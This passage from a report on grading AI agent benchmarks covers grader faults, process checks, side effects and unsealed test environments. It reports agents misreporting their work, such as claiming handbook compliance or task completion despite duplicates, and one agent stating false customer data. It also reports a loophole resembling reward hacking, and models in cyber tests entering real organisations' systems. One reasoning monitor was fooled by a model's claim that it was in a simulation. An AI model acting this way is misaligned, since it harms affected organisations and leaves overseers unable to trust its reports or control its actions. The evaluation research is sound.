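2. It resets the database and runs the reference solution on it.
3. It calculates the hash of the result and compares the two.

The program never restores the agent's database. This doesn't affect the first verdict, which τ-bench's own software uses, because the program records the agent's hash before replacing the database. But if a separate program requests a score after the session has ended, step 1 reads the reference solution's records, which are still in the database, instead of the agent's, so the comparison always succeeds.

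Chen's own test software scored runs this way. To demonstrate the fault, Chen created a run in which the agent says goodbye without changing anything. The run passed the database comparison, and it would have passed the whole task if no particular words were required.

Chen had stored 4,320 runs by four agents on 30 shop tasks. To correct the scores, Chen replayed every recorded tool call on a clean database and compared the final records again. All 33,402 tool replies matched the originals exactly, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. The number of runs that passed the database comparison fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

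| Agent | Success before correction | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

After the correction, DeepSeek's agent dropped from first place to third. Its original lead was too small to be statistically clear. The two agents now above it are clearly ahead of it, but the gap between those two is also too small to be statistically clear.

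Of the 1,491 runs that fail under the corrected scoring, 1,244 had passed before, so b in the earlier formula, the share of wrong runs that pass, is about 0.83. No run moved from fail to pass, so the fault produced only wrong passes. A pass under the faulty sequence raised the odds that a run was correct by only about a fifth. The corrected scores may still be slightly high, because Chen kept the text search that accepts "400" when the correct answer is "40".

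Other users had already reported that the grader alters the database and adds the reference solution's actions to the record of the agent's actions. One of these users examined 2,334 airline runs in a public archive and found the extra actions in 65%. In 58 runs, the record contained the complete reference solution although the agent had called no tools. Anyone using those records to study how agents work would have attributed the reference solution's actions to the agents.

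τ²-Bench avoids this fault by replaying the agent's actions and the reference solution in separate new databases. Replaying has its own problems, though. Users have reported that a tool whose reply depends on the current time can answer differently the second time. Some tools also save a change and then report an error, and a lenient replay can credit the agent with records it never produced.

A few runs with known answers would expose the most serious faults in a grader. Chen proposes that a grader must reject a run that does nothing, reject one that says the right words without changing the records, and accept the reference solution. It must also leave the agent's database unchanged when it scores a run. Chen tested these rules and four others by planting faults in graders, as mutation testing does in programs. The rules caught 54 of the 57 faulty versions that behaved differently from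 the original. The three they missed were graders that hid their own errors.

### Good work that doesn't match the expected record

A record check can also reject a good result that its author didn't foresee. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the flight task in which the model found a loophole. A distressed customer wants to change flights on a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids this, so the expected result is a refusal and an unchanged reservation.

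The policy lets any passenger change cabin, including those in basic economy, and lets passengers in the higher cabins change their flights. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a solution based on these rules: upgrade the customer first, then move the flights by two days. The records no longer matched the expected ones, so the run failed.

The policy allows each step and the customer pays for the upgrade, so Anthropic calls the solution legitimate. It adds that in other settings, getting around an intended limit could count as *reward hacking*, meeting a goal as stated but in an unintended way.

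A database comparison allows different routes to the same records, but here two sets of records are defensible, depending on whether the task serves the customer or the airline. The task's author can accept both or close the loophole in the policy. Closing it seems to work, since Anthropic found that the model stopped using the workaround when the policy included the airline's intention to prevent any path to a change.

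Mistakes in the tasks also cause wrong fails. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists known problems in 24 of the 50 and offers the other 26 as a cleaner set. Some expected records contain the wrong passenger details, and some requests are impossible because their dates have passed. In the worst cases, the reference solution breaks the policy by cancelling a flight that the agent may not cancel, or by issuing a compensation certificate to a customer who doesn't qualify. An agent fails such a task by following the policy and can pass by ignoring it.

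Sierra corrected many of these tasks in *τ³-Bench* (2026), using audits and fixes from Amazon, Anthropic and others. Some faults may remain. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, reports that even after revision, τ-bench contains unsolvable tasks and tasks with more than one possible answer.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) used two model judges to rate how well the expected behaviour in the 50 corrected airline tasks fits the policy. The average scores were 5.3 and 3.8 out of 10. These scores are weak evidence of further errors, because the judges also deducted points for missing steps, and the tasks usually state only the final outcome.

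Repeated runs can help find broken tasks. Anthropic advises that if a leading model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. This check will miss a task whose reference solution breaks the policy if agents often make the same mistake, because some of their runs will pass.

To avoid unsolvable telephone tasks, Barres and colleagues build each task from small parts. Each part has a step that causes a problem (such as turning on airplane mode), a step that fixes it, and a condition that shows it is fixed. A program confirms that the conditions hold after all the fixes and not before. This proves that the expected solution works, but somebody still has to read the policy to know whether it allows the agent to use that solution.

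## Correct results reached by breaking the rules

CXBench, a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, tests whether agents follow the rules and whether they reach the right result. Yu and colleagues give an example of two identical bank disputes and fault the agent that never told the customer to confirm her complaint in writing.

The missing notice could leave the customer without the disputed money for weeks. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, published by the US regulator for consumer finance, a bank may require written confirmation within 10 business days of an oral complaint. If the bank needs longer than that to investigate, it must normally credit the disputed money to the account in the meantime. It doesn't have to if it required written confirmation and didn't receive it in time. A customer who never hears about the requirement may miss the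 deadline.

### From a rule to a verdict

To grade process compliance, somebody has to decide what following or breaking each rule would look like in a trace. Yu and colleagues extracted 55 obligations from regulations, merged the duplicates and wrote 53 *rule cards*. The card for the bank's notice works roughly like this:

| Part of the card | Bank dispute |
|---|---|
| Source | Regulation E, section 1005.11(b)(2) |
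| When the rule applies | The customer complains orally and the bank requires written confirmation |
| What the agent must do | Tell the customer about the requirement and give the address |
| Evidence in the trace | The agent communicated both facts |
| Check | The notice comes before the agent asks the customer to approve the dispute |

The regulation requires the notice "when the consumer gives the oral notification", which doesn't identify an exact point in a conversation. Yu and colleagues chose the request for approval as the cutoff because a grader can find it in the trace.

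The grading program checks the order of events, the agent's permissions, and whether the submitted details match those the customer approved. The model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, checks a list of requirements that depend on wording and must cite evidence in the trace for each finding. A run passes on process only if it passes every program check and every item on the judge's list, including items the judge rates as minor.

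Writing such rules by hand takes time. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks traces against them. But if a company's instructions leave out a legal duty, a tool that reads only those instructions won't find it.

Checking whether an agent followed the rules requires the trace, because the agent's own account can be wrong. In one task from *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow a long company handbook, the agent should have put an employee's departure on hold and asked for help. The paper reports that GPT-5.5 instead revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure, then described this as completing the required steps. In nearly every failed run, the agent ended by confidently claiming that it had followed the handbook.

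Checking each action separately can also miss a violation. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $100 without a manager's approval, and it makes three $80 refunds on one order. Each refund is within the limit, but the $240 total exceeds it. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) uses its title as the term for runs that break a policy even though every step passes its own check.

Even a complete trace may lack a fact the rule depends on. Suppose a customer asks the agent to send an invoice to a colleague who left the company yesterday. If no tool reply mentions the departure, the trace will look compliant. Wu and Gong (2026) address this in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* by checking each proposed action against a separate graph of the organisation's records.

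### What CXBench found

Yu and colleagues published CXBench in October 2026. They ran seven models once on each of 120 tasks, for 840 runs in total. The agent reached the right outcome in 582 runs (69.3%), but only 116 (13.8% of all runs) also passed the process checks. The other 466, or 80.1% of the runs with the right outcome, failed those checks.

If a run counts as correct only when it passes both checks, the outcome check accepts every correct run (a = 1) but also 466 of the 724 wrong ones (b = 0.64). Passing the outcome check therefore raises the chance that a run is correct from 14% to only 20%.

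| Field | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

Adding the process check also changed the models' ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 tied for the best outcome score at 77.5%, but GLM passed both checks in 21.7% of its runs and DeepSeek in 13.3%. GPT-5.4 reached the right outcome less often than DeepSeek but passed both checks more often. The exact ranking is uncertain because only six of the 21 pairwise differences were statistically clear.

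The model judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 runs, so the result depends heavily on its accuracy. A software engineer reviewed 120 traces from GPT-5.4-mini and agreed with the judge on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.69). The engineer agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 fail verdicts but only 23 of its 33 pass verdicts. The judge was therefore slightly too lenient on this sample, so its errors don't explain the low scores. However, the team had used these traces to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

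The engineer's agreement suggests that the judge applied the rules as intended, but it doesn't show that the rules describe the law correctly. Yu and colleagues say that a failed check is not a legal finding. Some of their rules come from company procedures, such as one that requires an insurance agent to read a summary of the policy before checking whether the caller has the authority to report a claim. The cited regulations don't require this order. Agents broke the rule in 47 of the 466 runs, and without it, 24 Qwen3.6-Plus runs would pass both checks instead of 18.

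### Letting the agent draft and the system submit

By default, agents in CXBench can't submit anything themselves. The agent prepares a draft, such as a dispute, and a simulated customer reviews the important details. The system submits the draft only if the customer confirms it and the details still match. If the agent tries to submit directly, the system blocks the attempt and records it. A check of the trace would reveal an unapproved dispute only after the agent had filed it.

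Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with and without this control. With it, 25 of 120 runs passed both checks. Without it, the agent could submit directly, and only one run passed. But the grader still penalised direct submission, even though the agent now had permission to do it. With all the submission checks removed, 22 runs passed, and the difference between 22 and 25 could easily be due to chance.

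The rescoring may be too generous, because it also removed the checks that the customer had confirmed the draft and that the submitted details matched it. When the researchers removed only the ban on direct submission, nine runs passed. Another 13 passed only after the researchers removed the remaining checks, and some of these may be real failures to get the customer's approval. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many unapproved submissions the control prevents.

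The control also relies on the agent to follow most other rules. In one insurance run, the agent gave the required notices with its first draft, then replaced that draft with a corrected one. The customer confirmed the new draft and the system submitted it. The final record was right, but the agent had never checked whether the caller was authorized to report the claim. The judge also found that the agent hadn't properly carried the notices over to the new draft.

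Stricter controls can stop legitimate work. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, tested several of them on τ²-Bench with a GPT-5.4 agent. Guards written in code raised success from 86.5% to 96.9% on airline tasks where the agent should prevent a forbidden change, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where the agent should make a permitted one.

Their own system uses a second model to track the required steps and give the agent the next one. It scored 97.9% on the first set of airline tasks and 58.7% on the second. Across the airline, shop and telephone tasks, it raised the average chance that all four runs of a task succeed from 42% to 62%. Telling an agent what it still has to do seems to work better than just blocking its actions, although the evidence comes from the system's developers.

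### Procedure-aware evaluation

In March 2026, Cao and colleagues looked for broken procedures among successful runs on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks. The runs came from GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Their method, *procedure-aware evaluation*, scores each run along four axes:

- *Utility* is whether the run succeeded under the benchmark's own rules.
- *Efficiency* covers the time, computing and tool calls the agent used.
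- *Interaction quality* includes whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.
- *Procedural integrity* is whether the agent followed the policy and told the truth about the policy, the data and its own actions.

They then apply a *gate* to the successful runs. A success counts only if a GPT-5 judge finds that it also passes six yes-or-no tests, two on interaction quality and four on procedural integrity.

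| Model and tasks | Success before the gate | Success after the gate | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Mistral, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Kimi, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

GPT-5 stayed in first place, but Mistral fell from second to third on the shop tasks. The share of shop tasks on which GPT-5 succeeded in all four runs also dropped, from 58% to 24%.

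In one rejected success, Mistral quoted a customer $69 for an upgrade. The customer agreed, and the agent charged $209 to his gift card. The final records matched the expected ones because only the quoted price was wrong. In another, GPT-5 looked up a customer and saw that her membership was "regular", but told a human colleague that she was a Gold member, as she had claimed. The colleague might then have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

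Both faults are serious, but neither agent skipped a required notice like the bank's. False statements about data or policy made up 55% of Mistral's violations on the airline tasks. The 27% to 78% range therefore covers more than process compliance, so it isn't directly comparable with CXBench's 80%.

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition. They look for runs in which the agent skips a check the policy requires but still reaches the right result.

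Cao and colleagues read all 131 of the airline successes that the judge had rejected and confirmed 124 of the rejections. The judge's rejections were therefore usually right, but this check doesn't measure how many violations it missed. The simulated customer caused some of the apparent violations. In one run, it approved a new booking in the same message that ended the conversation. GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking, but the judge marked it down for not making it.

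### Should a check grade the result or the path?

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, in line with its broader view that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. *DynSTEER* (2026) similarly criticises graders that compare every run with a single reference path, because they penalise valid alternatives. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives the simple example of two independent lookups, which an agent can make in either order.

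The argument for process checks is that the company owes the customer some of the steps themselves. The agent can't substitute something else for the bank's notice, because the customer has a right to receive it. Anthropic's guide doesn't rule out such checks, and its example of grading a refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and send a confirmation. CXBench also allows some variation in the path, since the agent can give the notice in its own words.

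A useful way to judge a required step is to ask whether skipping it would harm anyone even if the records came out right. If an agent charges a customer without asking, the customer loses the chance to refuse, so the agent must get consent first. Two independent lookups can happen in either order because the order harms nobody.

The insurance rule about reading the policy summary is harder to classify. An agent that skipped the summary may have learned the same facts from another tool, or it may have guessed correctly. A correct guess does no harm this time, but the agent may guess wrong for the next customer, so a company has reason to check for guessing. It should check whether the agent had the necessary facts before it acted, because requiring a call to one particular tool would fail agents that found those facts elsewhere.

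Process checks also require the policy to have one clear meaning. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026), a later study by the March paper's lead author, found that seven of τ²-Bench's 50 airline tasks depend on ambiguous rules. For example, an agent may compensate a customer for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", but the rule doesn't make clear whether a customer who keeps the reservation qualifies.

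In two tasks the agents were expected to grant the compensation, but they usually withheld it, and only one of 24 runs passed. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of its runs on the seven ambiguous tasks and 64.5% on the others. Kimi and Mistral each did only about five percentage points worse on the ambiguous tasks. Grading the steps wouldn't solve this problem, because the judge would also have to choose an interpretation.

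Correcting individual tasks can leave the policy ambiguous. Cao found that one task in the revised benchmark, τ³-Bench, permits Claude Opus 4.5's workaround of upgrading a basic economy ticket before changing the flights, while another task forbids it under the same policy. One clarifying sentence in the policy would settle both cases.

Sometimes the expected result breaks the policy. One of Mistral's rejected successes moved a trip from LaGuardia to JFK, although the airline's policy forbids changing the destination. Cao's later audit includes what appears to be the same task, and the task's reference solution makes the same change. An agent can't satisfy both the record check and the policy on such a task, so failing it doesn't show whether the agent follows rules.

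### How strict grading inflates failure rates

Both studies reject a run for a single violation, however small. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate ignores severity. It rejected one run because Kimi said that basic economy flights can't be modified but didn't mention that the passenger could upgrade the cabin. The gate treats that omission the same as charging a customer $140 more than he agreed to pay.

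Rigid grading has produced misleadingly low scores elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Its score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed problems with the grading and the tasks, and ran the model in a less restrictive setup. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from fixing the grading alone.

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit makes sense for comparing agents, but a bank can't offset a missing legal notice with good work elsewhere in the conversation. A grader can fail a run for omitting a mandatory step and score less important faults separately.

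CXBench's judge already labels each finding as critical, major or minor. A second score based only on critical findings and the program's checks for legally required steps would show how many of the 466 rejected runs had serious faults.

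## Unrequested changes and effects nobody measured

An agent can give every required notice, reach the right result and still make a change nobody asked for, such as the duplicate payment request in the dinner task.

That task comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps. Abrich planted one fault at a time in correct runs, as mutation testing does in programs, and used the benchmark's own tests to grade the results.

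### Extra changes that pass the tests

For 48 AppWorld tasks, Abrich repeated the last write (a change to stored data) from the correct run. Repeating a write is often harmless. For example, marking a bill as paid a second time leaves it paid. So a separate program counted the changes to each database table before the tests graded the run.

The tests passed 39 of the 48 runs and rejected nine. In 33 of the passing runs, the repeated write hadn't added any change to the count, so Abrich doesn't treat them as errors. The other six were wrong passes. Three came from versions of the dinner task, and three from a task of adding songs to a queue, where one song ended up in the queue twice. The tests therefore missed the added change in 6 of the 15 runs that had one.

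The second benchmark, WorkArena, has agents fill in forms on ServiceNow, a platform for running office work. Here the edited runs filled in one extra field, such as the category of an incident report. All 36 valid runs passed.

WorkArena has a script on the page that sets a flag when somebody changes a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag before the grading program reads it. Grading after every field helps only partly. According to Abrich, this is because the browser reports a change to a text field only when the user moves on to something else. If the agent fills in the extra text field last and then submits the form, the flag is set and cleared in the same step. A repaired copy that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

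Abrich also planted ordinary mistakes, such as leaving out a step or writing the wrong value.

| Planted fault | Wrong passes in AppWorld | Wrong passes in WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect work | 0 of 168 | 0 of 93 |
| Unrequested change | 6 of 48 | 36 of 36 |

WorkArena did pass nine runs that left out a field, but the form already contained the right value by default.

The table doesn't show how often agents make unrequested changes, or how often these benchmarks miss them. Abrich chose the faults after reading the tests' code, so the contrast partly reflects where Abrich looked. Abrich cites a study by Sun that offers some support. Sun altered correct final records in three benchmarks, and the official graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes. The ten they missed were all extra changes in a benchmark called ToolSandbox.

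Agents sometimes repeat payment requests even when nobody has planted the fault. The published AppWorld runs, by agents from 2024, include 249 in which the agent created a payment request. In 29 of these, the agent made the same request twice, and in six of the 29 the database ended up with both copies. All 29 runs failed the tests, so none was wrongly passed, but they came from other tasks, and the tests for some of those tasks do count the requests.

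The gap also affects training. Three published methods reward agents based on the results of AppWorld's tests, and their training tasks include the dinner task. A run with a duplicate request would receive the same reward as a correct one, so the training would not discourage duplicate requests.

### Writes the user never authorised

Another way to find extra changes is to list what the user's request authorises and look for anything else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in SABench, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a set of authorised writes. *Collateral damage* is every successful write outside that set:

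collateral damage = successful writes − authorised writes

In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software fault. The only authorised write is a reply to that email, although the benchmark also lets the agent mark the email as read. Four of the eleven models tested also commented on the related support ticket, which is collateral damage even though the reply meets the goal.

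The formula uses sets, which contain each item only once, so if the agent replied to the same email twice, the calculation would omit the second reply. Catching AppWorld's duplicate payment request this way would require a list that records how many times each item occurs.

The eleven models attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs. Agents made unauthorised writes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Most of the 12.8% comes from 45 ambiguous tasks. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so no writes are authorised and any write counts as collateral damage. These tasks also have no goal conditions, so the benchmark counts the goal as met whatever the agent does.

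| Tasks | Runs | Runs that met the goal | Of those, runs with unauthorised writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 495 | 495 (automatically) | 192 (38.8%) |
| Clear | 1,716 | 1,477 | 60 (4.1%) |
| All | 2,211 | 1,972 | 252 (12.8%) |

The 4.1% (margin of error 2.2% to 6.4%) is therefore the better estimate of how often an agent finishes a clear request and also does something extra. The 12.8% depends on how many ambiguous tasks the designers included. Guessing between two emails is still a fault, since the agent may send a confidential document to the wrong person, but it is misleading to call such a run a completed task with a side effect.

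On the clear tasks, the agents made unauthorised writes in 145 runs. In 85 of those runs they also missed the goal, so an ordinary check of the result would already reject those 85. For example, an agent that replies to the wrong email usually leaves the right one unanswered.

About half of the runs with collateral damage (169 of 337) had an effect that someone outside the workspace could see, such as an email to a client. About 135 of those 169 runs were on ambiguous tasks. Only about 2% of runs on clear tasks had an unauthorised effect outside the workspace.

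A goal score is a poor guide to which model makes fewer unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

SABench measures whether a write was authorised, not whether it did harm. The client's account manager might welcome the extra comment on the ticket. Three people who hadn't written the benchmark judged 106 possible writes without seeing its labels. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. In the other six, the majority would have allowed a write that the benchmark forbids. They reached no clear majority on the remaining 28, so part of the boundary is a policy decision that somebody has to make before an agent starts work.

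### Effects that no final record contains

Comparing records or writes can't reveal every external effect. In the dinner example, a coworker might see the duplicate request and pay twice before the agent deletes it. If an agent charges a card twice and refunds one payment, the final balance is right, but the customer may have been short of money for three days.

Simulated environments often leave such effects out on purpose. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar, so that agents could work on them safely. The copies don't reproduce notifications, because the agent can't see them and the researchers considered them irrelevant to the grade. That is reasonable for checking whether a meeting exists at the right time, but an agent that cancels and recreates the meeting five times may send every guest ten emails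 and still leave the calendar correct.

Agents also use up money and people's time. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) compared the same models on the same tasks in four kinds of agent software. The rates of duplicated actions were nearly identical, but a run in OpenAI's Codex used about 153,000 tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), compared with 12,000 in the simplest set-up. The agents could also ask a simulated colleague for help, which took 15 simulated minutes each time. An agent that asked about everything could leave excellent records but take up a colleague's whole day. Li recorded tokens and the colleague's time separately because neither would appear in the services' data.

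Delayed effects are especially hard to check. In AGIBenchmark, an agent can't tell whether a "pending" booking went through. A request to send an email poses the same problem if it gets no response, and the email may still go out later. If the agent finds nothing in the Sent folder and sends the email again, the customer may get two copies.

Li tested nine models on simulated services that create such faults. The six strongest models checked whether an action had gone through before retrying it. This habit kept duplicates to 0.5% of runs when the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, but it led to duplicates in 56% of runs when the request was still on its way.

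Li also proves that looking first can't solve this problem. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent can't distinguish it from a lost one. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must eventually resend it, so it will also resend a delayed request if the delay is long enough. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay, which few services publish.

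A checker who reads the records at the end of a run faces the same limit. Li's grading program lets every outstanding request finish before counting duplicates, which is possible because the services are simulated. The agents' reports could not replace this check, because the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### When a test environment isn't sealed

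Before relying on a closed test environment to prevent an agent from affecting outside systems, somebody has to confirm that the environment really is closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which nobody had checked this. In July 2026, the company reviewed about 141,000 runs of tests that measure how well its models can attack computer systems. It found three incidents in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems without permission.

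The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a practice system. According to their instructions, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew. Checking for the hidden information can show whether a model found it, but not whose systems it entered along the way. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

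In September, Anthropic reported that the review's first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. A fourth incident, from January, was found among those runs in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

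Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and continued the task. A model's written reasoning can also mislead a checker that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning and found that they would have missed one of the three incidents, because they treated the model's statement that it was in a simulation as true.

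Anthropic thinks that testing every route to the internet before the exercises and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Testing the routes checks the environment and doesn't depend on what any agent does in it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which testers had deliberately given a model internet access. The model still took unauthorised actions, but the testers at least knew that its actions could reach real systems.

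### What each remedy still misses

Several remedies extend a check beyond the requested result, and each has its own blind spot.

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting new records | Duplicates of the requested change | Changes to anything it doesn't count |
| Comparing the full state before and after | Any lasting change to the stored data | Changes the agent later undid, and effects elsewhere |
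| Keeping a log of writes | Changes the agent later undid | Writes in systems that keep no log |
| Making actions reversible | Unwanted changes before they become final | Anything that has already left the system |
| Checking again later | Late changes and complaints | Still later effects, and harm nobody reports |

**Counting** takes the least work. Abrich's one-line fix for the dinner task also worked for the song queue, where the new line checked that the agent had added the right number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted 13 earlier runs by real agents that the original tests had passed. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music that nobody asked for, which a count of songs in the queue can't detect.

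**Comparing the full state** would have caught the music if the database stores whether a song is playing. Pysklo and colleagues compare every table before and after a run, and fail the run if any change is neither part of the task nor on a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Somebody has to write that list, and the comparison can miss real changes to the fields on it.

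Comparing the approved changes with the actual ones can reveal changes that never appear in the agent's commands. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The command and the invoice are both correct, but a *trigger*, a rule that makes the database act automatically, also adds a notification that nobody approved. Zhang and colleagues also had 12 runs in the ToolSandbox benchmark add a reminder nobody had requested. The benchmark's goal checks passed all 12, but the comparison rejected them all.

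**A log of writes** shows changes that are no longer visible in the final state. Li's log records every effect, so a refunded double charge still counts as two charges. But the log has to come from the system that stores the data. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines MedAgentBench, a benchmark with simulated medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the tool replies that the request "executed successfully", although no code makes the change. The benchmark's designers documented this simplification in their paper, but the agent doesn't see that explanation. The grading program then uses the reply as its evidence, so a log of such replies would list changes that never happened.

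Somebody also has to read the log and recognise what doesn't belong. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, use a model judge with a list of criteria written before the run. Such a list can't anticipate every extra thing an agent might do, so their system checks the trace separately for unrequested effects, such as an additional item in a shopping cart. Models may not be very good at this yet. Abrich cites a test in which GPT-5.5 identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs that contained a harmful side effect, the best score of the models tested on that category.

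**Reversible actions** give the checker time to act. Zhang and colleagues' system, EffectMatch, runs the agent's command in a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database can still cancel. It compares the changes with the approved ones, then saves or cancels the whole group. In 27 runs with a planted fault, such as the unapproved notification, it cancelled the changes every time. A program that inspected only the agent's command allowed all 27. The comparison takes milliseconds, but writing down the approved outcome takes much more work. For most of their tasks, the researchers took that outcome from an earlier correct run, which a company wouldn't have for a new customer's request.

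A database can cancel a change, but an outside service usually can't take back an email. For such services, EffectMatch can only compare the result afterwards and stop later steps from building on it. Another approach is to make repeated requests harmless with an *idempotency key*, a label that the agent attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the first result instead of acting again. When Li let every service accept these keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when it tried again. Keys only prevent duplicates, so they don't help if the first email went to the wrong person.

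An agent can also ask before it acts, much as CXBench's agents draft a dispute for the customer to approve. SABench tested three models with an instruction to ask before writing to anyone outside the workspace or to anything the user hadn't named. Runs with unauthorised writes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The second drop would probably be smaller in real use. Nobody in SABench answers the agent's question, so an agent that asks about a clear request fails, while a real user could say yes and let it continue, though answering would take the user time.

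**Checking again later** catches some delayed effects, but it is hard to know how long to wait. In one of Li's experiments, the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and waiting an hour was long enough in only 82% of cases. Li chose that range, so delays in real services may be shorter or longer. The fourth incident in Anthropic's tests went unnoticed for about seven months. Other people may also have edited the same records by the time of a later check, which then has to separate the agent's changes from theirs.

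### "No effect found" and "not measured"

A simple pass or fail doesn't show whether a checker who found no side effects looked in the right place or didn't look there at all.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this with three verdicts. A run is *exact* if its changes match the approved ones, *diverged* if they don't, and *indeterminate* if EffectMatch can't establish that it saw all the changes. Before calling a run exact, EffectMatch must confirm that it can observe or block every route by which the agent's command could make a lasting change. If it loses contact with an outside service after sending a request, the verdict is indeterminate and later steps have to wait, whereas an ordinary check might report a pass because nothing looked wrong.

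There can be many undecided cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues turned the descriptions of benchmark tools into individual requirements, such as that a phone line must be active before a customer can buy more data for it. They then used a program to test the tools against these requirements. On τ²-Bench, the program couldn't grade 96 of 180 requirements because none of its test calls reached the relevant data. Counting those 96 as passes would have more than doubled the number of requirements that seemed to have been properly tested.

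Abrich's WorkArena results need the same care. Of the 84 planned comparisons, 36 were valid. The other 48 produced no usable result, in some cases because the form wouldn't let the agent fill in the extra field. Abrich counts these as neither passes nor rejections. Counting them as rejections would have lowered the share of edited runs that passed from 100% to 43%, without any evidence that WorkArena had rejected any of them.

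A useful report of "no side effects" therefore lists which records the checker read and when. If an agent emails a customer, the report might state that no other message left the company's mail server within an hour, and that nobody measured what the customer did after reading the email. Anthropic's first count of three incidents was accurate for the runs it had searched, and the fourth was in a set the search had missed.

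Blocking an agent's access to outside systems can justify a finding of "no effect" there, even if nobody monitors them. If a test machine has no internet connection, its agent can't have emailed anyone. But someone has to try the connection and see it fail. In Anthropic's tests, the only evidence that access was blocked was an instruction to the model, so outside effects should have been listed as "not measured" from the start.

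## Choosing and combining checks for a task

Suppose an online shop's software has been dropping the cents from refunds since 1 November, so a customer who is owed $18.75 receives $18. The manager asks an agent to fix the fault, repay the affected customers, and write them a note that cites the refund policy. The job involves code, money and a cited source, so no single check covers all of it.

One way to choose the checks is to work backwards from what could have gone wrong:

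1. Write down what must be true if the task succeeded, including what must not have changed.
2. For each item, name the evidence that would show it to be false.
3. Pick the cheapest check that reads that evidence.
4. If that check isn't reliable enough, add one whose errors have a different cause.
5. List whatever no check examined.

The list in step 1 should be written from the request before anyone looks at the agent's work. Rosset and colleagues found that when a single model call both wrote the criteria and applied them, the model tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. Models also invent requirements. When the task was to find a concert and songs by its performers, an early version of the researchers' system deducted points for missing ticket information, which the user hadn't requested.

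### The refund task, item by item

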